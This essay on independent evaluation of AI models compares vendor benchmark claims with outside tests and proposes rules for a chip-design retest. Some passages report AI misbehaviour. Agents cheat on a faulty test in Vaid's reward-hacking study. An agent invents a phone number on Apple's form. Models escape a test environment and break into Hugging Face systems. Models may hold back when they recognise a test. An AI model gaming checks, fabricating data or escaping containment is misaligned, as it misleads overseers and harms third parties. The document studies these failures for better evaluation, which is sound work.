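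Even careful analysts get different answers from different collections of tests. scaling01 estimated how long before K3's launch American companies had released equally good models. The estimate was 1.2 to 1.6 months using Artificial Analysis's index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for how hard each test is. The second estimate was preliminary and relied partly on Moonshot's own scores. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and expected K3 to look somewhat better on benchmarks than in everyday use.

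K3's coding strength seems to have been real. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 67.2% on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the highest of any model, compared with 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

CAISI found a similar pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese company, in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures implied that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

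CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results, on a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond. A badly installed copy of V4 would probably have done worse on that test too, so bad installation is unlikely to explain its low scores elsewhere. Here are seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks, with Opus 4.6 for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
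|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 32% (estimated) | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 60% |
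| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | Mostly private | 46% | 63% |

V4 matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on most of the public tests and did much worse on both private ones. DeepSeek may have trained its model on the public questions or very similar ones. But the private tests also cover different skills, and V4 fell well behind on a public cybersecurity test too. The table doesn't show whether the gap comes from such training or from V4 being better at some skills than others.

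CAISI turned all the results into a single ability score for each model, using a method from school testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

The method then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's published scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, which means Opus 4.6 had about three times V4's odds of solving any given task. If V4 solved half of a set of tasks, Opus 4.6 would solve about three quarters.

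The formula that gives each model a single score assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. V4 clearly doesn't fit that assumption well, since it beat Opus 4.6 at competition mathematics but lost badly on PortBench. An uneven model's score depends on how many tests of each kind the calculation includes. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, which is reasonable, though other weightings would be reasonable too.

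CAISI's estimate is still the better guide to V4's overall ability, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to feature after seeing them. But DeepSeek's comparison is more useful to a student who wants help with science questions, and CAISI's own table supports that comparison.

A similar disagreement arose in July over Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI again reproduced the developer's scores on two public tests, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

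### o3's 25% and 10%

The best-known American example dates from December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the model scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test, which Epoch published on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3.

OpenAI had not necessarily made up its results. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that the results the company published in December included a second, lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. People remembered the best result, 25%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per question or tested on different problems, since OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290.

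The different problems can't explain the whole gap if the original 180 were among the 290. Solving 10% of 290 problems means solving 29, and even if all 29 were in the original set, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set. The rest of the gap must come from the harness, the computing budget or the model.

The model had changed as well. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, OpenAI said the released o3 was "tuned for speed". Customers therefore couldn't get the conditions behind the 25% figure, and may not have got the same model either. The figure could be accurate for what OpenAI achieved in December and still be a poor guide to what customers would get in April.

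### Separating the causes

Several things changed at once with o3, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each one mattered. Other cases give some idea of how large each effect can be.

A model's score can depend heavily on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives K3 a score of 44 at maximum effort on a later version of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis gives it 17 at low effort, apparently on the same version. Moonshot ran all of its K3 benchmarks at maximum effort, so a customer who chooses low effort shouldn't expect the launch scores.

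Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index from different tests, which lowered K3's score from 57 in July to 44 later, even though the model hadn't gotten any worse. A reader who compared K3's July score with a new model's December score would badly misjudge the progress in between.

The harness includes details as small as the wording of instructions. Z.ai recommends a prompt for mathematics problems that asks the model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score. When CAISI left this prompt out, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10%. CAISI used the prompt for its published results.

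*The model version* can differ even when the name is the same, as with the Llama 4 variant that Meta submitted to Chatbot Arena. Open-weight models also vary by host, because many companies run them and some preserve less of the original accuracy than others. Artificial Analysis began measuring these differences in August. CAISI avoided the problem with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 by running them on servers it rented itself.

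Error seems to have played a small part in these cases. In its launch post, Moonshot wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had stopped it on 10% of the tasks in Kimi Code Bench. The later model card gives 10 tasks out of 80, which is 12.5%. Someone probably put a percent sign after the count. An outsider who saw only the launch post could not have noticed the discrepancy.

### Evaluators have interests too

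CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In CAISI's press release for its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore has an obvious incentive to find that Chinese models are behind.

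CAISI is also somewhat selective in how it presents its results. One chart in its V4 evaluation shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside the CAISI benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind". CAISI had fixed its whole set of benchmarks in advance, but for its half of the chart it picked the ones that made V4 look bad. Readers can correct for this because CAISI published all nine results in a table.

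CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train on it, but this also means that nobody else can check the scores. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles written by a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, provides a partial check. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on those puzzles and by 16 on PortBench. CAISI ran both tests, so the results are not fully independent, but a bias in the design of PortBench would not have affected the puzzles.

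CAISI also publishes findings that don't suit its mandate. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best one for similar performance, but it later found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Commercial evaluators may want to stay on good terms with the companies they rank, some of which could become customers. This would push them in the opposite direction from CAISI. Evaluators with quite different interests reached compatible conclusions about K3. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, the two governments and Prime Intellect, in its nanoGPT runs, all placed it behind the best American models on at least some important tests, and Moonshot agreed. No single interest explains all of these results, so the ranking is probably right.

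### Which models get measured

These cases are not a random sample of vendors' claims. Outsiders mostly test famous models, and journalists mostly write about the tests that contradict the vendor. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. CAISI's mandate directs it toward Chinese companies, so its comparisons can't show whether American vendors exaggerate less.

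No outside test showed that Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai or OpenAI had invented a score, and in several cases outsiders got nearly the same number under similar conditions. This is reassuring about those four companies but is weak evidence about vendors in general. Even if the four were a random sample, finding no invented scores among them would be compatible with up to 60% of vendors inventing scores.

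The cases don't support lowering vendors' figures by a standard amount either. K3 scored 0.2 points below Moonshot's figure on DeepSWE's official leaderboard and 7.4 points below on Terminal-Bench, where a rival that Moonshot hadn't tested dropped just as much. o3 scored about 15 points below OpenAI's figure on FrontierMath. The largest disagreements were over what a set of scores showed about the model's general ability, and they arose mainly on subjects the vendor had left out.

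All of these comparisons concern benchmarks, which outsiders can rerun. Moonshot's accurate reporting of its DeepSWE score is a reason to trust its other benchmark scores, and perhaps a small reason to trust its descriptions of K3's demonstrations. Readers still can't tell from it whether K3's 48-hour chip design was the first attempt or the fifth.

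## How an independent evaluation should be run

An evaluator could measure how reliably K3 designs chips by giving it new chips to design, under rules fixed before anyone sees a result. Most of these rules are easy to follow, and each prevents one way a truthful report could mislead readers.

### Choosing the claim and the tasks

An evaluation should test a claim that is clear enough to refute, such as that K3 can turn a two-page specification into a layout that passes a stated set of checks, within 48 hours and without help, at least half the time. "K3 can design chips" is a poor claim to test, because almost any result could count for or against it. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what they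 can claim afterwards. The guidance is for automatically graded tests and formally excludes long agent tasks, but much of it applies to them too.

Evaluators should also preregister the evaluation, writing down the tasks, pass marks, grading and analysis before they start. Otherwise they could pick whichever task supports the conclusion they want, as anyone could have done with the database operations in the CCC test. NAAIMES describes evaluators drafting even the report before they set up the model. If the plan turns out to be bad, they can change it as long as readers can see the change. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations, lets evaluators revise their goals but asks them to show how the results influenced the revision.

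The evaluation should use held-out tasks, which the developer could not have seen or trained on. Keeping tasks secret is hard because an evaluator who tests a model through the company's own service sends the company every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect evaluators' secrets. METR runs its private tasks on an open model only if it can find a host that keeps none of the data.

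Evaluators themselves can also spoil held-out tasks. They usually have to adjust the prompts and harness for each model. If they do this on the tasks they report, the score rises partly because the setup fits those tasks. NAAIMES calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. With ten chip specifications, that would leave two or three for the final test, so a small evaluation needs separate practice tasks.

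### Counting, grading and publishing

Every run that starts should count, including those that crash or run out of time, unless the plan listed the reason for excluding them. Otherwise a tester can dismiss each failure as a technical fault and report a perfect record.

When evaluators compare models, NAAIMES says the grading should always be identical, but prompts may differ if the aim is to see each model at its best. By the same reasoning, each model can use the harness that suits it, as long as all the models get the same budget and tuning effort. Equal time isn't enough because, as Zihao Wang points out, one run can use far more machines, software licences and human attention than another of the same length.

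Without a record of human interventions, a report can credit an agent with something it failed to do by itself. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment from March 2026 in which Claude Code and Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated when working alone, but Claude Code succeeded when people guided it.

Graders should have no stake in the result, and it helps if they don't know which model did the work. When a language model grades the work, evaluators should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample.

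Evaluators should then publish the logs, the costs and the failures. To avoid selective publication, METR publishes its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also asks evaluators to explain why they built a test and which uses of the model its results apply to.

Publishing everything conflicts with keeping tasks secret, since logs reveal the tasks. An evaluator running a one-off test can publish everything afterwards. But an evaluator that has paid people to attempt more than a hundred tasks can't replace all those tasks after testing each model, so it has to keep some of the record private.

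### An app in ten days

The App Store test by Kapoor and colleagues followed most of these rules. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so they asked for only a simple app. They counted the test as a success if Apple published the app in its store. They also recorded each human intervention and whether it reflected a weakness of the agent.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a public harness called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac, an email account and the developer accounts it needed. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers reported two dry runs, which exposed faults in the setup but stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Readers therefore know that the main run was the agent's first attempt at submission, though not at preparing an app.

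In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. They restarted OpenClaw after a crash, approved the release, and dealt with security dialogs in which Apple blocks simulated clicks. The researchers attributed only one intervention to the agent, which forgot where it had stored its login details and had to ask. They counted the crash as an infrastructure fault, which they flagged as a judgment call. That choice seems right for measuring what the model can do, but a customer using OpenClaw would have had to restart it too.

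The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, which raised the bill substantially. Partway through the wait, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its notes without being asked, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Reporting a cost of $1,000 per app would therefore greatly overstate what a spammer would have to pay.

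The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, which was visible only in the logs. It could have asked for help, as it had with the login details. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app despite the fake number, the useless sound switch and a badly formatted screenshot.

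Kapoor and colleagues draw six recommendations from this test and from earlier ones:

1. State which capability the test measures and what a success would show.
2. Allow people to clear incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did it.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Have a second agent watch for problems during the run.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost.

Live monitoring might have caught the phone number before Apple received it. But a group could follow all six recommendations, run five such experiments and write up only the best one. A seventh recommendation should require groups to commit, before they know the result of an experiment, to publishing it.

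The researchers acknowledge several limits of their method. Nobody can repeat such a run exactly, and judging it takes experts a lot of time. The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss things. Agents with internet access will also find more ready-made solutions each year, which makes it hard to compare this year's agents with next year's. This agent never had to answer an objection from Apple's reviewers, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a rejection.

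### METR's time horizon

METR takes the opposite approach and measures reliability over more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its main result for each model is a time horizon, the length of task that the model would have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model runs, so K3's 48-hour run doesn't give it a 48-hour horizon.

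To measure human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The contractors know less about each task than someone who does such work every day, so METR thinks their times are probably too long, which would make models look better. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the times too short, because the people who failed might have needed longer.

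METR tunes the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and people look for runs that passed by cheating, and several reviewers settle the doubtful ones. METR then fits a curve, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *β* were 1, the model would reach 80% only on tasks a quarter as long.

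The curve is an average over tasks that differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Results on the Erdős problems were similarly split.

The method has become less reliable because the tasks are too short for the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are longer than 16 hours. Longer tasks take many hours of human work to calibrate. If three people each attempted 20 tasks of 80 hours, they would need 4,800 hours in total, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

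METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent can pass an automatic check without doing what the check is meant to measure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that passed it.

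When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

A leaderboard that counted only passes would have ranked these models in the wrong order. Luna would have scored about 94% in that setting and Opus 5.5 zero, although Opus 5.5 was the one following instructions.

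The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The sentence is harmless and true of many test setups, so evaluators should publish their exact instructions.

Reading the code worked well as a check, since an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record, 59 cheated as well, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. An evaluator who wants independent runs should therefore prevent agents from seeing one another's work.

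Vaid's experiments show that the pass rate on a bad test can mostly measure willingness to cheat, and that the same model can behave very differently after a small change in its surroundings. The percentages don't estimate how many passes on ordinary benchmarks are false, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and each task was a programming problem that an agent could pass only by cheating.

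### Ten new chips for K3

K3's chip-design run is a good candidate for a retest because the model's weights are public and the design tools are free.

Chip engineers with no ties to any AI company write ten new specifications, plus a few for practice. Each is for a small chip that runs a different tiny language model, within stated limits on area, clock rate and memory. At least some should use SkyWater's manufacturing process, so that a factory could make the chips. Before the first run, the organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the specifications and hidden tests, so readers can check later that nobody changed them.

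K3 and two rival models each get one run at each of ten specifications. Ten runs at a single specification would better measure how much results vary by chance, but they wouldn't show how a model does on new chips. The organisers can rerun a few failures afterwards and report those results separately.

Developers may suggest a harness and settings for their own models, based only on the practice specifications. The organisers then freeze the setup. Every run has 48 hours and the same budget, with no access to the internet or to other runs. Nobody helps with the design, and the organisers log any restart.

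The agents can use one set of tests while they work. A separate computer then runs a second, hidden set, which compares the circuit's output with that of a reference program. The hidden tests use much longer texts because some faults appear only after several words. The separate computer also repeats the area and timing analysis with the original files. Zihao Wang warns that an agent could otherwise "solve" a timing problem by relaxing the clock target.

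Finally, an expert who doesn't know which model made which chip reads the designs and their logs. The expert looks for copied circuits, stored answers and choices that would make the chip useless in practice. A second expert reviews a sample of the same designs to show how much the verdicts depend on the reviewer.

The three models would use up to 1,440 hours of agent time, but the runs could all happen at once. If each design took a day to review, one expert would need about six working weeks to review 30, so human review might take longer than everything else.

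The organisers would publish these details for every run.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Specification, model version, harness and settings | Others can repeat the run |
| Hours, tokens and dollars used | An agent may have given up early or run out of money |
| Interventions, with times and reasons | Readers can separate the agent's work from people's |
| Public and hidden tests passed | A large gap suggests a design that fits only the public tests |
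| Area and timing under each set of conditions | A circuit can compute correctly but be too big or too slow |
| Expert's verdict | Tests can miss copying and useless designs |
| Final result, including crashes and timeouts | Every run stays in the count |

Ten runs would leave a good deal of uncertainty, as the exact 95% intervals show.

| K3's successes in ten runs | Interval for its success rate | Reading |
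|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–31% | The launch task was probably unusually easy for K3, or the run unusually lucky |
| 1 | 0.3–45% | K3 can do such work, but probably fails more often than not |
| 5 | 19–81% | K3 may be useful where failures are cheap and easy to spot |
| 8 | 44–97% | The launch run was probably a fair example of K3's work on small chips |
| 10 | 69–100% | K3 designs small chips of this kind reliably |

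A score of zero could also mean that the organisers had set K3 up badly, so they should first have K3 repeat Moonshot's original task a few times. If it succeeds on the original task and fails on all the new chips, the choice of task probably explains the launch result. If it fails on both, the setup may be worse than Moonshot's, or Moonshot may have been lucky. This control would work less well for K3.1 Pro, because its training data may include the published design.

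If K3's designs passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones, that would cast doubt on Moonshot's use of the word "verified". Designs that computed correctly but missed their timing targets would suggest that K3 is better at writing logic than at finishing a layout.

Comparisons between the models would still be rough, as they were in Prime Intellect's runs. Two equally good models with eleven successes between them would split them 8 to 3 or more unevenly about 7% of the time. Even ten successes would not establish whether K3 could design a large chip, or whether any of its chips would work once manufactured.

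### What outsiders do worse

Outside testers often have less access, money and time than the developer. In *Independent Evaluations*, an older report, the US government agency NTIA judged that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but doubted that self-assessment would be enough.

Poor access can stop good evaluators from answering their question. In the summer of 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In a more successful review at Anthropic in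 March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Cost also limits what outsiders can test. Kapoor and colleagues could afford a $1,000 experiment, but no university could easily repeat the run in which 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. The company may be the only organisation able to measure a success rate for results at that scale.

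Outsiders may also fail to get the best from a model. The developer knows which prompts and settings suit it, while an outsider may use a faulty copy without noticing. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to check early on that their results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones. This is sensible, but it can make the evaluation less independent. An evaluator who looks for mistakes whenever a score is below the developer's, and stops looking once the two scores agree, will tend to reproduce the developer's score. Comparing scores on a separate public benchmark, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, is safer.

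Careful testing is slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, and in May 2026 it still had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Moonshot announced K3's successor 14 weeks after K3, so a thorough evaluation can describe a model that customers are about to replace. Testing before release avoids this problem but may be rushed, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes.

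Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test, partly because a capable model would probably have guessed. They argue that this matters little for measuring capability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. That holds when the agent succeeds, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model might have held back, and NAAIMES warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Companies' own tests have the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer them.

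The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. The companies have an interest in keeping outside assessments secondary, but their argument has merit on elicitation and cost. A developer is often best placed to find the most its model can do, while an outsider is often best placed to check whether anyone else can get the same result.

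### Access and standards

Companies could remove several of these disadvantages. Kapoor and colleagues ask them to give evaluators access to models before release and to offer a legal safe harbour for testers whose work might break the terms of service. Without that protection, a researcher who looks for embarrassing failures risks a ban or a lawsuit.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends placing evaluators inside companies continuously, with access like that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact narrowly defined secrets, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The arrangement is meant for judging safety practices, but the evaluators could also read the complete logs behind a launch demonstration.

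Money for the evaluation could come from a common fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues want. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money. But the Forum belongs to the AI companies, so someone else should choose the evaluators.

Two voluntary standards cover different parts of the problem. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluators must have enough access, resources and time, control their methods and the presentation of results, and be open about how they worked. At a minimum, they must be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally they would also see its internal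 workings. STREAM covers what developers write in their model reports, and it began with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A company could follow STREAM fully and still publish a chip demonstration without saying how many runs it made.

Adan and colleagues object that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting of standards like AEF-1. Their example is a 2025 joint test of AI agents, for which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no public record of Kenya running any models. The Kenyan researchers may have preferred that division of work, but if an institute can't run a test, it can't repeat the test when it doubts the result.

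### Who can require a test

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, the Commission's draft rules of April 2026 specified that this covers the model's weights, the systems that host it and every level of access the company gives its own staff.

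The EU's code of practice for AI models requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning serious harm on a large scale. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the code also calls for giving outside evaluators free access. In the United States, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's safety requirements, but does not measure what its models can do.

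These rules mainly cover dangerous capabilities, and none clearly requires a company to let outsiders repeat a compiler or chip demonstration. A large customer could make a retest a condition of buying. Anyone with enough computing power, a few chip engineers and the public weights could run K3's ten-chip test without Moonshot's cooperation.
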